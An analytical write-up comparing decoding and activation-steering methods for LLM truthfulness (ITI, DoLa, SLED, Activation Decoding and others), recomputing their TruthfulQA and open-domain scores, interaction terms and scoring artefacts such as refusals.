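ITI appears to be ahead on written answers, and DoLa on multiple choice. But Chuang and colleagues evidently didn't run ITI themselves. All three ITI figures are identical to those Li and colleagues had published, and the columns the ITI paper doesn't report are blank.

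The copied row comes from a restricted version of ITI. Li and colleagues trained it on only 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, about 41, for a fair comparison with few-shot prompting, which is limited by how many examples fit into the prompt. When they trained ITI on half the benchmark, it scored 28.8 on MC1 instead of 25.9, although its Truth*Info score was slightly lower, at 42.3. DoLa leads this fuller version by 3.4 points on MC1, compared with 6.3 for the restricted one.

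The Truth*Info column has a worse problem, because ITI's 43.5 is the product of its truth and informativeness scores, while DoLa's 40.8 is close to the share of answers that are both true and informative. Which method leads on LLaMA-7B depends on which definition we use. ITI leads by 43.5 to 41.4 if we compare products, but DoLa leads by 40.8 to about 38 if we compare shares. ITI's share is an estimate. Dividing its product by its truth score of 49.1% gives the missing informativeness score, 88.6%, and 38% is about the smallest overlap those two scores allow. Chuang and colleagues' figures for DoLa and the unmodified models all lie within a point of the corresponding minimum.

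The same calculation gives 96.5% informativeness for Li and colleagues' unmodified model. ITI therefore raised truthfulness by 17.5 points and lowered informativeness by about 8. DoLa raised truthfulness by 11.7 points while rejections fell, so none of its gain can come from declining to answer more often. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose by 13.9 points with DoLa and roughly 9.6 with ITI.

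### What declining to answer does to the scores

Suppose a model attempts a share w of the questions and gets a share a of those right. It declines the rest, and the judge counts every refusal as true but uninformative. Then

truth = 1 − w(1 − a)

informativeness = w

true and informative = wa

product = w[1 − w(1 − a)]

If a model is right on 60% of the questions it attempts, and it attempts 90% of all questions, it scores 64% for truth and 54% for answers that are both true and informative. If it attempts only 80%, truth rises to 68% and the combined share falls to 48%. If it attempts everything, both figures are 60%. These scores differ only because the model attempts a different share of the questions, not because any of its facts have been corrected.

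Unlike the share, the product peaks at w = 1/[2(1 − a)] when a is below one half. A model that gets 30% of its attempts right scores 30 if it always answers, but 35.7 if it declines 29% of the questions at random. On LLaMA-7B, ITI's drop in informativeness from 96.5% to 88.6% would by itself raise the product from 30.5 to about 33, which accounts for 2.5 of the 13 points ITI gained. The other 10.5 must come from better answers, or from refusals concentrated on questions the model would have got wrong.

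One of Chuang and colleagues' examples shows the effect in the other direction. Unmodified LLaMA-33B replied that it had no comment and received full marks for truth, but with DoLa it gave a detailed, incorrect answer and received none.

A model can also avoid a false statement without using the words that count as a rejection. When Li and colleagues asked LLaMA-7B which cities get more rain than Seattle, it gave Seattle's rainfall, then named New York and Miami and gave their rainfall too. With ITI, it gave only Seattle's rainfall. The judge rated the original response false and the ITI response true, although the model no longer answered the question.

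### LLaMA-2 chat models

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts*, ran DoLa and Inference-Time Intervention as baselines for their own method, Activation Decoding, which beat both on Truth*Info, the share of answers that are both true and informative. The last column below is calculated from their figures and gives the percentage of answers that are true after excluding rejections.

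| | Truth | Informativeness | Truth*Info | Rejections | True when not rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unmodified | 62.9 | 92.8 | 55.8 | 12.7 | 57.5 |
| 7B, ITI | 66.5 | 85.9 | 52.5 | 21.6 | 57.3 |
| 7B, DoLa | 61.1 | 97.1 | 58.5 | 7.2 | 58.1 |
| 13B, unmodified | 66.5 | 91.1 | 57.5 | 13.6 | 61.2 |
| 13B, ITI | 66.6 | 91.1 | 57.8 | 13.5 | 61.4 |
| 13B, DoLa | 68.1 | 91.8 | 60.0 | 13.0 | 63.3 |
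| 70B, unmodified | 68.8 | 78.3 | 47.1 | 30.0 | 55.4 |
| 70B, ITI | 68.8 | 78.3 | 47.1 | 30.0 | 55.4 |
| 70B, DoLa | 71.8 | 82.5 | 54.3 | 23.0 | 63.4 |

On the 7B model, ITI appears more truthful and DoLa more useful, but neither method changes accuracy much on the questions the model answers. If we hold that accuracy at 57.5% and change only the rejection rate, the formula predicts a truth score of 66.7 for ITI and 60.6 for DoLa. The reported scores are 66.5 and 61.1. The change in rejection rate can therefore explain nearly all of either method's effect on this model's truth score.

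ITI increased rejections by 8.9 points and reduced true answers by 5.3 points and false answers by 3.6. DoLa reduced rejections by 5.5 points and increased true answers by 3.7 points and false answers by 1.8. These are net changes, so they could hide corrections that an equal number of new errors cancelled out. The set of attempted questions also changes from row to row, and the questions a model declines may be harder than the rest.

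The judge seems to have been lenient towards refusals. With ITI, 21.6% of the 7B model's answers were refusals but only 14.1% were uninformative, so at least 7.5% must have been refusals that the judge marked as informative. Those count towards Truth*Info. If we count only true answers that aren't refusals, ITI lowers the score by 5.3 points instead of 3.3, and DoLa raises it by 3.7 instead of 2.7.

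On the 70B model, by contrast, DoLa most likely improved some of the answers. Rejections fell by 7 points, which at constant accuracy would have lowered the truth score to 65.7, but the score rose to 71.8. Greater willingness to answer can't explain that increase. The 7.2-point gain in Truth*Info is also larger than the roughly 4.8 points that Sun considers reliably detectable on this benchmark. The 13B model shows the same pattern, but its 2.5-point gain is too small to rely on.

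ITI, by contrast, had almost no effect on the two larger models. On the 70B model, all seven of its TruthfulQA scores match the unmodified model's to the decimal. Chen and colleagues say that ITI doesn't perform well at these sizes but give no reason. Scores like these would result if tuning had set the intervention strength near zero. Whatever the cause, we would learn nothing about how the methods combine by adding DoLa to that version of ITI.

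Chat training alone doesn't explain ITI's poor results. Li and colleagues also tested two instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B, Alpaca and Vicuna. ITI raised Alpaca's truth score from 32.7 to 66.6 and Vicuna's from 55.6 to 88.6. Informativeness, calculated as before, fell by less than 2 points for Alpaca and by about 9 for Vicuna, so refusals can't explain most of the improvement. Vicuna's starting score wasn't far below that of LLaMA-2-7B-chat, where ITI added only 3.6 points. The difference could lie in the models' training or in how Chen and colleagues reimplemented and tuned ITI.

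DoLa's multiple-choice gains shrink too. LLaMA-2-7B-chat scores 33.5 on MC1 unmodified and 33.7 with either method. On the 13B and 70B chat models, DoLa lowers MC1 by about a point, although *Quantized but Deceptive* reports that DoLa improves the 13B model's multiple-choice scores. Chen and colleagues also tested DoLa on the base LLaMA-2-7B, where MC1 fell from 28.5 to 27.5, whereas Chuang and colleagues had found a rise of 6.6 points on the original LLaMA-7B. The missing softmax that inflates MC2 can't explain this difference because it barely affects MC1. The difference comes from either the newer base model or the implementation.

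Chen and colleagues didn't test ITI and DoLa together. If their separate effects on LLaMA-2-7B-chat added, the pair would score 55.2 on Truth*Info, slightly below the unmodified model and 3.3 points below DoLa alone. Adding ITI to DoLa would therefore improve this score only if the two methods had a positive interaction of more than 3.3 points.

### What each method learns from TruthfulQA

ITI has an advantage over DoLa on TruthfulQA because its directions come from labelled TruthfulQA answers. In the main experiments, Li and colleagues split the questions in half, found the heads and directions on one half and tested on the other, then swapped the halves. They therefore never steered an answer with a direction found using the same question. They chose the number of heads and the steering strength using 81 questions from the same benchmark.

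This procedure prevents the method from memorising answers, but the training and test questions still share their authors, categories and style. TruthfulQA's true answers often deny the question's premise, with phrases such as "there is no" or "nothing happens", and a direction learned from them could partly encode that pattern. Several of LLaMA-7B's steered answers to questions about matters of opinion take this form. When asked for the healthiest food by any metric, the model named fruits and vegetables before steering, but with ITI it replied that no single food is healthiest.

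DoLa uses labels only to choose its layer range, and that choice hardly mattered for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA. When Chuang and colleagues let DoLa select from all the even-numbered layers, which requires no labels, it scored 32.0 on MC1, 63.9 on MC2 and 31.2 on MC3, compared with 32.2, 63.8 and 32.1 using the upper half alone.

A higher TruthfulQA score for ITI may therefore reflect familiarity with the benchmark as well as a better way of intervening. The effect of familiarity is hard to estimate. Sun tested another trained method, a small network that adjusts the logits, and found a gain of 7.5 points when its training data overlapped with TruthfulQA and 1.0 when it didn't. But in Sun's second experiment, the score with the same degree of overlap was 1.5 points lower than with greedy decoding.

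Other datasets give a fairer comparison. With directions and settings taken from TruthfulQA, ITI raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from 35.7 to 40.2. Li and colleagues suggest that the similar question format helped. Chen and colleagues compared both methods on open-domain questions, again training ITI's classifiers on TruthfulQA. These are the exact-match scores for LLaMA-2-7B-chat:

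| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 44.4 | 21.8 | 19.6 |
| ITI | 46.5 | 23.5 | 19.7 |
| DoLa | 45.2 | 22.7 | 20.4 |

On the 7B chat model, ITI does better than DoLa on two of the three datasets, even though it wasn't fitted to them and refusals get no credit. This result is better evidence that ITI can improve the model's factual answers than its higher truth score on TruthfulQA is. However, the gains are small, and on the 13B and 70B models ITI adds at most 0.1 points, while DoLa adds between 0.2 and 1.5.

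Several of Chen and colleagues' exact-match scores are higher than the corresponding F1 scores, which is impossible under the standard definitions because an exact match always has an F1 of 1. Their program may have accepted any output that contained the reference answer. If so, these figures aren't comparable with exact-match scores from other papers.

### ITI added to few-shot prompting

The comparisons of ITI and DoLa lack a joint condition, but Li and colleagues' test of ITI with few-shot prompting has one. The prompt contained answered TruthfulQA questions. The heavy overlap on Truth*Info is easier to understand once we recover informativeness as before:

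| | Truth | Truth*Info | Informativeness (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 31.6 | 30.5 | 96.5 |
| Prompting alone | 49.5 | 49.5 | 100.0 |
| ITI alone | 49.1 | 43.5 | 88.6 |
| Both | 53.5 | 51.4 | 96.1 |

Prompting and ITI each bring LLaMA-7B to almost the same truth score, but prompting scores 6 points higher on Truth*Info because it loses no informativeness. Combining them raises truth by only 4 points over prompting alone and lowers informativeness by almost as much.

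The interaction on truth is −13.5 points, so ITI's uninformative answers don't fully explain the overlap. If each method had removed its share of the false answers independently, the pair would have reached a truth score of about 62, not 53.5. A likely reason for the overlap is that the examples in the prompt and the steering directions give the model much the same information. Li and colleagues state that the prompt and the directions both used 5% of the benchmark's questions, though their appendix gives 10% for the prompt.

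DoLa uses almost no information from those labels, so replacing prompting with DoLa would remove this source of overlap. DoLa's gains could still overlap with ITI's if both methods bring out the same knowledge already in the model.

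## Inference-Time Intervention combined with SLED

The closest published experiment to a test of ITI with DoLa combines ITI with SLED instead. On LLaMA-2-7B-chat, the combination raised MC1 by about three times the sum of the gains from each method alone, but its MC2 score was barely higher than ITI's alone. This is partly because of how SLED changes the logits and partly because of how the experiment scored the answers.

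### How SLED changes the logits

*SLED* (Zhang, Juan and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that training directly pushes the final layer's prediction, but not those of early layers, towards the words that follow in real text. Early layers' predictions should therefore be further from the truth, and the paper confirmed this for three LLaMA-2 models on 200 true statements. This means the change from an early layer's logits to the final layer's should point roughly towards the right token.

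If the right token were i, calculus would give the ideal direction. Let P_n be the probabilities at early layer n, and let e_i be a distribution with all its probability on token i. The gradient of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, taken with respect to the early logits, is

(P_n − e_i)/τ

where τ is the softmax temperature, normally 1. Moving the logits against this gradient raises token i and lowers every other token in proportion to its probability. SLED works backwards from the move that the network actually made to the tokens that would best explain it:

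1. Keep the k tokens with the highest final logits and give all others a very low score, such as −1,000.
2. For each early layer n and each kept token i, compute the cosine similarity between logits_n − logits_N and P_n − e_i. It is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Replace negative values with 0 and square the rest.
3. Add up each token's values over all early layers and divide by the total for all tokens. The result, m_i, is the "latent" probability of token i. Layers with a clear match automatically count for more.
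4. Adjust the final logit of each kept token, where p_i is its final-layer probability and α is the "evolution rate":

new logit_i = logit_i − (α/τ)(p_i − m_i)

In an invented example with one early layer and three tokens, the early logits are 0 for "Olympia", 2 for "Seattle" and 0 for "Spokane", and the final logits are 2, 2.2 and 0. Greedy decoding would choose Seattle. The cosine similarity is 0.68 for Olympia and negative for the other two, so Olympia gets all the latent probability. With α = 1, the new logits are 2.58, 1.68 and −0.06, and Olympia's probability rises from 0.42 to 0.68.

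In an arithmetic problem about overtime pay, LLaMA-2-7B-chat wrote "5 x $10 = $50" without multiplying by the overtime rate of 1.2. Zhang and colleagues list the estimates from seven early layers for the token after "10". Six favoured another multiplication sign, and only layer 31, the last before the output, favoured the equals sign. With SLED, the model included the extra multiplication and reached the right total.

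To check the underlying assumption, the SLED paper compared the actual and ideal directions on 10,000 pairs of tokens and layers. Most of the cosine similarities were positive, and the paper concludes from this that the directions are very close. But a positive cosine only means that the angle is below 90 degrees. The check also didn't include steered models.

### Why SLED may suit a steered model better than DoLa

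SLED keeps the final layer's logits and adds a limited correction, while DoLa replaces the final layer's ranking with a ranking by log-ratios. This could matter after steering, because any shift that steering produces in the final logits keeps its full weight in SLED, even where the comparison with early layers cancels it. At temperature 1, SLED changes each logit by at most α and the margin between two tokens by at most 2α, whereas DoLa has no such limit. With α = 1, a token more than 7.4 times as probable as another will still rank above it after SLED's correction.

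The protection depends on α. In the earlier toy case, steering put the true token ahead by 0.50 to 0.42, and DoLa switched the output back to the false one. If we treat the rest of the vocabulary as one token, SLED's latent estimate also favours the false token, but the true token stays ahead as long as α is below 0.16. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 10 and found that lower values worked better for chat models and larger models.

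SLED also contrasts the final layer with every early layer, including those below the steered heads. On LLaMA-7B, IBM's ten best heads start at layer 11, so about a third of the layers carry little or no steering. (The best heads in LLaMA-2-7B-chat may be in different layers.) When SLED contrasts the final layer with these early layers, the difference includes the whole steering effect. The latent estimate then tends to favour the tokens that steering raised, and SLED raises them further. The combined gain could therefore exceed the sum of the two methods' separate gains, but nobody has measured this.

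Replacing the model's output with the latent distribution appears risky even without steering. When Zhang and colleagues did this with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, MC1 fell to 25.21, compared with 35.62 for the unmodified model and 37.08 for SLED. On FACTOR, the same replacement beat the unmodified model by 63.59 to 56.78, so the latent distribution contains useful information. Zhang and colleagues also found that adding DoLa to Activation Decoding cut MC1 by about 2 to 9 points on four models, whereas adding SLED changed it by less than a point.

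### The combined test

Zhang and colleagues report these scores for LLaMA-2-7B-chat on TruthfulQA. The interaction terms are calculated from them.

| | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 35.62 | 57.46 | 32.07 |
| SLED | 37.08 | 63.86 | 32.90 |
| ITI | 36.60 | 65.62 | 34.89 |
| ITI and SLED | 43.33 | 65.75 | 37.66 |
| Interaction | +5.27 | −6.27 | +1.94 |

On MC1, SLED alone adds 1.46 points and ITI alone adds 0.98, but together they add 7.71. On MC2, SLED alone adds 6.40 points and ITI alone adds 8.16, but together they add 8.29. SLED therefore adds only 0.13 points to ITI's MC2 gain, so almost all of its improvement overlaps with ITI's. On MC3, the two methods together add slightly more than the sum of their separate gains.

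Out of 817 questions, the MC1 percentages correspond to 291 correct answers for the baseline, 303 for SLED, 299 for ITI and 354 for the two combined. If the separate gains had simply added, the combination would have answered 311 correctly, 43 fewer than it did. Adding SLED to the steered model produced a net gain of 55 correct answers, which is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. Even if SLED had made all 299 of ITI's correct answers wrong and corrected 354 others, the net gain would still be more than two standard errors from zero.

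The interaction is less certain because it also depends on how SLED affects the unsteered model. If we treat SLED's effects on the two models as independent, the 43 extra questions amount to two standard errors when SLED changes the outcome on about 460 questions across both comparisons. The more outcomes SLED changes, the weaker the evidence, but the paper doesn't report these counts. The interaction of 5.27 points is close to the 4.8 points that Sun considers reliably detectable.

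Multiple-choice scoring involves no random sampling, so rerunning the same two models would give nearly the same numbers. Zhang and colleagues didn't test how much the results vary with how ITI learned its directions or with the choice of settings. They tuned SLED on about 5% of the data and don't say whether they tuned it again for the steered model. The unmodified and SLED rows come from their main comparison, while the ITI rows come from a separate table of combinations.

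### Why MC1 and MC2 disagree

The two measures can disagree in this way even when the methods don't interact inside the model. Suppose a question has one true answer with a probability of 30%, a popular false answer with 40%, and two minor false answers with 15% each. Each method multiplies the true answer's weight by 1.2 and the minor false answers' weights by 0.2, and the program then rescales all the weights to sum to one. Using both methods applies both multiplications.

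| | True | Popular false | Each minor false | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Either one alone | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Both | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.51 |

Each method alone removes most of the probability from the minor false answers, leaving little for the other to remove. Their gains in MC2 therefore overlap, with an interaction of −0.07. But their small boosts to the true answer together raise its probability above that of the popular falsehood, so the interaction on MC1 is +1.

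The real scores fit this pattern. Each method alone raised MC2 by 6 to 8 points and MC1 by less than 1.5, so most of the probability it moved didn't change which answer ranked first. Little of the overlap between their gains arises because one method leaves the other less room for improvement. If each method had independently removed the same share of the probability on false answers as it did alone, the combination would have reached an MC2 of 70.8. That is only 1.2 points below the 72.0 predicted by adding the separate gains, and well above the actual 65.75.

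An unusual scoring choice complicates this reading. Like Chuang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues leave out the final softmax on TruthfulQA multiple choice, but they also leave it out for the unmodified model. This makes their comparison fairer, but it also makes an answer's score a sum of raw logits, which have no fixed zero point. Adding the same constant to every logit at one position changes the answer's score but not the probabilities.

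Omitting the softmax raises the unmodified model's MC2 by about as much as SLED does. With the softmax, that model scores 33.66, 51.29 and 24.91. Using these conventional scores in the "neither" row would give interactions of +3.31, −12.44 and −5.22, and MC3 would switch from more than additive to overlap. The appendix confirms that the unmodified model and the other methods were generally treated the same way, but it doesn't mention the run with ITI alone. If that run kept the softmax, the interaction terms mean little.

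### The cutoff in SLED

SLED's cutoff could also have produced some of the gain. In multiple choice, it works like DoLa's plausibility filter, subtracting about 1,000 points from an answer's score for each excluded token. ITI changes which tokens are in the top k, and this can raise or lower an answer's rank without any contribution from the early layers.

A test of SLED's settings on part of FACTOR suggests that the cutoff matters a lot. LLaMA-2-7B-chat scored 64.0 unmodified and 72.5 with the best settings. It also scored 72.5 with α = 0.01 and k = 20, where the comparison with early layers can change a logit by at most 0.01. With the same α and k, the base model rose from 52.0 to 66.5, close to its best score of 68.0. Nearly all of the improvement on this test must therefore come from the cutoff or some other difference in scoring.

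FACTOR's long passages differ from TruthfulQA's short answers, so the cutoff may matter less in the combined test. Running the steered model with α = 0 and the same k would show whether it does, but Zhang and colleagues report no such control. In greedy text generation, the cutoff has almost no effect because the highest-scoring token is nearly always in the top k.

### Which version of ITI

Zhang and colleagues tested ITI on only one model, LLaMA-2-7B-chat, because a steered version was publicly available. They don't say which version they used, and Hugging Face has at least two: likenneth's *honest llama2 chat 7B* and jujipotle's *honest_llama2_chat_7B*. Likenneth, who calls the ITI paper "my recent preprint", built an intervention learned from TruthfulQA into the model's weights. Likenneth's page doesn't mention held-out questions, the steering strength or the number of heads. Jujipotle's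 *honest llama 7B*, a steered version of the older LLaMA-7B, used a strength of 15 on 48 heads.

If Zhang and colleagues used likenneth's version, their model was trained on some of the test questions. Li and colleagues split the questions into halves, but that doesn't solve the problem here, because a downloadable model has only one set of directions and the MC1 scores cover all 817 questions. The overlap would inflate both ITI's score and the joint score, so part of the inflation would cancel in the interaction term. Some could remain, since SLED may amplify whatever steering has raised, including answers learned from the test questions.

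ITI's scores here also differ greatly from the 33.7, 51.3 and 24.9 that Chen and colleagues report for ITI on the same chat model. After rounding, those three numbers are identical to the scores of the unmodified model in SLED's appendix, which Chuang supplied. The scores for the 13B and 70B models also match, so all nine are identical. Chen and colleagues therefore probably ran their multiple-choice tests with ITI switched off or set close to zero, although it did change the 7B model's written answers. If so, their multiple-choice results don't contradict the gains from ITI in the combined test.

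### Written answers and open-domain questions

Zhang and colleagues didn't test ITI and SLED together on written answers, which would have shown how the combination affects both truth and rejections. On its own, SLED raised LLaMA-2-7B-chat's truth score from 59.2% to 67.1% and its informativeness from 79.0% to 88.1%. Rejections fell from 17.5% to 11.0%, so the higher truth score doesn't come from rejecting more questions. Assuming the judge counted all rejections as true, accuracy on the questions the model did answer rose from 50.6% to 63.0%. In tests by Chen and colleagues, ITI increased rejections on the same model, so the two methods might offset each other's effect on rejections.

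The two papers' results can't replace a joint test because their baselines differ too much. The same unmodified chat model gives answers that are both true and informative 55.8% of the time in one paper and 38.7% in the other.

The comparison is better on open-domain questions because Zhang and colleagues built on Chen and colleagues' code, and both papers report identical exact-match scores for the unmodified 7B chat model. The last row is a prediction, since nobody appears to have run the two methods together on these datasets.

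| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 44.4 | 21.8 | 19.6 |
| ITI | 46.5 | 23.5 | 19.7 |
| SLED | 47.6 | 24.4 | 20.9 |
| Both, if the gains add | 49.7 | 26.1 | 21.0 |

A joint run would also avoid ITI's advantage on TruthfulQA, and the odd exact-match scores noted earlier wouldn't prevent a comparison within one program.

Inference-Time Intervention and SLED together would run at about the speed of SLED alone, because steering built into the weights adds almost no time. On LLaMA-2-7B, SLED took 30.4 to 34.6 milliseconds per token depending on k, compared with 23.6 for greedy decoding. SLED also needs a weaker repetition penalty than DoLa. On a set of reasoning questions, DoLa's usual penalty of 1.2 lowered LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy with SLED from 66.8 to 60.9.

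### SLED with other contrastive methods

The same paper combines SLED with Induce-then-Contrast Decoding (ICD), a method introduced in *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2023). ICD makes a deliberately unreliable copy of the model, here by fine-tuning, and subtracts the copy's predictions from the original's. It doesn't steer the original model's activations. In the combined method, SLED adjusts the original model's logits before the subtraction.

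| | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD | 46.32 | 69.08 | 41.25 |
| ICD and SLED | 46.87 | 72.09 | 43.64 |
| Interaction | −0.91 | −3.39 | +1.56 |

ICD alone beats ITI and SLED together on all three scores. Adding SLED to ICD raises MC1 by only 0.55 points and MC2 by 3.01, while adding it to ITI raises MC1 by 6.73 points and MC2 by 0.13. So SLED doesn't produce a large MC1 gain with every method it is combined with. The ICD baseline may not be strictly comparable, however. Its MC1 of 46.32 doesn't correspond to a whole number of questions out of 817 (378 would give 46.27 and 379 would give 46.39), so it may come from a different set of questions or another paper.

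Adding SLED to another method can improve that method's score without beating SLED alone or even the unmodified model. On LLaMA-2-13B-chat, the older contrastive decoding method, which contrasts the model with its 7B version, scored 28.15 on MC1, and adding SLED raised this to 36.47. But the unmodified 13B model also scores 36.47, and SLED alone scores 37.09.

### DoLa with ITI, and the newer steering methods

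A short search found no published experiment that runs DoLa on a model steered with ITI, and no test from 2025 or 2026 that adds any layer contrast to ITI or its successors ACT and REAL. Such tests may still exist. Google's account of SLED by Rashtchian and Juan (2025), *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*, repeats that the method combines with others and adds results on newer models, but it includes no new test with ITI. *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models* (2025) studies both DoLa and a steering direction in T5, an older Google model, but it aims to improve instruction following rather than truthfulness. *HICD* (2025) spreads out the attention of selected heads to provoke hallucinations, then subtracts the resulting predictions. It therefore combines an internal intervention with a contrast, but not one between layers.

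ACT, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, changes two things about ITI. It groups the training questions into clusters and learns separate directions for each, and it varies the strength at every token. A probe estimates how truthful the current activation looks, from 0 to 1, and the shift grows as that estimate p falls:

strength = α(1 − p + β)

Here α and β are constants. Combining ACT with a decoder such as DoLa or SLED creates a feedback loop that ITI lacks, because the tokens the decoder chooses affect later activations, which determine how strongly ACT steers the next token.

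Wang and colleagues combined ACT with few-shot prompting. On LLaMA-7B, Truth*Info was 23.0 with neither, 39.5 with prompting, 39.1 with ACT and 46.6 with both. The combined gain was 9.0 points less than the sum of the separate gains, but ACT still added 7.1 points to the prompted model. ITI added nothing to prompting in the same test (39.4 with both, 39.5 with prompting alone). ACT also changed the model's ordinary predictions less than ITI did, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.19 compared with 0.49. ACT is a promising method to combine with a layer contrast because it had a stronger effect than ITI while disturbing the model less, although we can't tell from the prompting results whether the gains would be additive.

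*REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps ITI's way of steering but changes how the heads are chosen. It compresses each head's activations into short sequences of discrete codes and ranks the heads by how well those codes separate true answers from false ones. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the 48 heads it picked overlapped little with ITI's 48. Across eight LLaMA and Qwen models, Zhan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 20% over ITI on truthfulness. If the chosen heads lie in different layers, DoLa may cancel more or less of the steering than it would with ITI. REAL's split of TruthfulQA, with 326 questions for training, 82 for validation and 409 for the final test, would also suit a new test of the combined methods.

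## DoLa combined with Activation Decoding

Nobody appears to have run ITI and DoLa together on open-domain questions, but Chen and colleagues combined DoLa with their own method, Activation Decoding. They published scores for neither method, each alone, and both together, using three sizes of LLaMA-2-chat on three datasets, which gives nine interaction terms from a single program.

Activation Decoding reads the model's activations without changing them, so the results of combining it with DoLa show how two decoding rules work together and provide only indirect evidence about steering.

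### How Activation Decoding works

If a model has learned that Apple owns Beats Music, its activations at the words "Beats Music" may already encode "Apple" before it starts to answer. Chen and colleagues tested this on CounterFact, a set of short factual prompts with the subject marked. They applied the vocabulary head to LLaMA-2-7B-chat's activation at the subject's last token in layer 26, and called an answer "activated" if it ranked among the top 50 tokens there. Among answers the researchers judged by hand, 81% of the correct ones and 24% of the incorrect ones were activated. In a larger set, where the wrong answers were CounterFact's false alternatives, the shares were 63% and 37%.

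Ordinary questions have no marked subject, so Activation Decoding looks at every token of the prompt:

1. At each prompt position i, it takes the activation x_i from one chosen layer, applies the vocabulary head W and a softmax, and reads off the probability of a candidate token v. This is the activation score, s(i, v) = softmax(W x_i)_v.
2. It turns the candidate's scores at all t positions into a distribution over positions, p(i | v) = e^s(i, v) / Σ_m e^s(m, v).
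3. It computes the entropy of that distribution, E(v) = −Σ_i p(i | v) log p(i | v). Entropy is highest, at log t, when the candidate is equally active everywhere, and lower when its activation is concentrated at a few positions.
4. It multiplies the candidate's final-layer probability by e^(−λE(v)), where λ is a strength between 0 and 1, and rescales the results to sum to one.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is which sense the medical condition hyposmia affects. Greedy decoding answers "Hearing". Activation Decoding chooses "Smell", which has lower entropy because it is strongly active at the word "Hyposmia".

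The entropy depends only on the prompt, so the program can compute it for all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary before the answer begins, and each token's penalty stays fixed throughout the answer. On 722 questions from Natural Questions, Activation Decoding took 207 seconds, compared with 168 for greedy decoding and 222 for DoLa. DoLa was 32% slower than greedy decoding in this test, whereas Chuang and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1 to 8%.

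Before using the penalty to generate text, Chen and colleagues tested whether it helps distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. The penalty raised AUROC from 72.1% to 74.2% on the hand-judged answers and from 70.8% to 72.7% on the larger set. DoLa raised it by 0.2 points on the hand-judged answers and lowered it by 1.8 points on the larger set.

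### How far the penalty can move a token

Taken literally, the printed formula makes only very small adjustments. Every activation score is a probability between 0 and 1, so e^s lies between 1 and 2.72, and the distribution over positions stays almost flat. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens, "Smell" scores 0.9 at one of them and zero elsewhere, and "Hearing" scores zero everywhere. Their entropies are 2.963 and 2.996, so with λ at 0.5, the penalty raises the probability of "Smell" relative to "Hearing" by 1.6%.

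The largest entropy gap the formula can produce, at any prompt length, is about 0.123. It occurs when a candidate scores 1 at about a third of the positions and 0 at the rest. The penalty can therefore change the ratio of two tokens' probabilities by at most 6% when λ is 0.5, the value chosen on TruthfulQA for the 7B model, and by at most 13% when λ is 1, the value chosen for the 70B model, so Activation Decoding should change the output only where two tokens are nearly tied.

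Yet on the 70B model it cut the rejection rate on TruthfulQA from 30.0% to 15.7%, which seems too large a drop to come from near-ties alone. The pseudocode in the same paper may explain this. It leaves out the second step and sums −s log s over the positions directly. Each position can then add as much as 0.37 to the penalty, so the total can be much larger, and a token that isn't active at any position receives no penalty. The pseudocode may be shorthand, or it may be what the program computes. Only checking the released code could show which formula produced the results.

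Under either formula, Activation Decoding probably overlaps with DoLa, because both apply the same plausibility filter to the same final-layer distribution and so reorder the same short list of tokens. Neither can choose the right token if it isn't on that list, whereas steering could have put it there. If only one token passes the filter, neither method has any effect.

The two methods can use the same probability when choosing the first token of an answer. Activation Decoding's score at the last prompt position is the probability that an intermediate layer gives to the candidate as the next token. If DoLa picks that layer as its premature layer, it subtracts the log of this probability. A high value therefore makes the candidate less likely to be chosen under DoLa, but more likely under Activation Decoding if the scores at most other positions are low.

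### Open-domain questions

On Natural Questions, LLaMA-2-13B-chat answers 33.1% of the questions correctly by exact match. DoLa raises this to 34.6 and Activation Decoding to 35.9. If the gains of 1.5 and 2.8 points added, the pair would score 37.4. It actually scores 35.0, so the interaction term is

I = 35.0 − 34.6 − 35.9 + 33.1 = −2.4

Combining DoLa with Activation Decoding scores 0.9 points lower than Activation Decoding alone, so the two methods interfere with each other rather than just overlap. Activation Decoding adds 2.8 points to the plain model but only 0.4 to a model already using DoLa. Having fewer errors left to correct would explain only 0.06 points of that difference, because two-thirds of the answers are still wrong.

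The published figures give the following exact-match scores and interactions for all nine cases:

| | Neither | DoLa | Activation Decoding | Both | Interaction | Both minus the better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, TriviaQA | 44.4 | 45.2 | 46.4 | 46.5 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| 7B, HotpotQA | 19.6 | 20.4 | 22.5 | 22.7 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 7B, Natural Questions | 21.8 | 22.7 | 23.0 | 23.0 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
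| 13B, TriviaQA | 63.0 | 63.2 | 64.5 | 63.6 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| 13B, HotpotQA | 23.8 | 24.5 | 25.6 | 25.5 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| 13B, Natural Questions | 33.1 | 34.6 | 35.9 | 35.0 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
| 70B, TriviaQA | 73.3 | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 70B, HotpotQA | 30.2 | 31.2 | 31.6 | 31.2 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| 70B, Natural Questions | 40.7 | 41.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | −1.5 | −0.3 |

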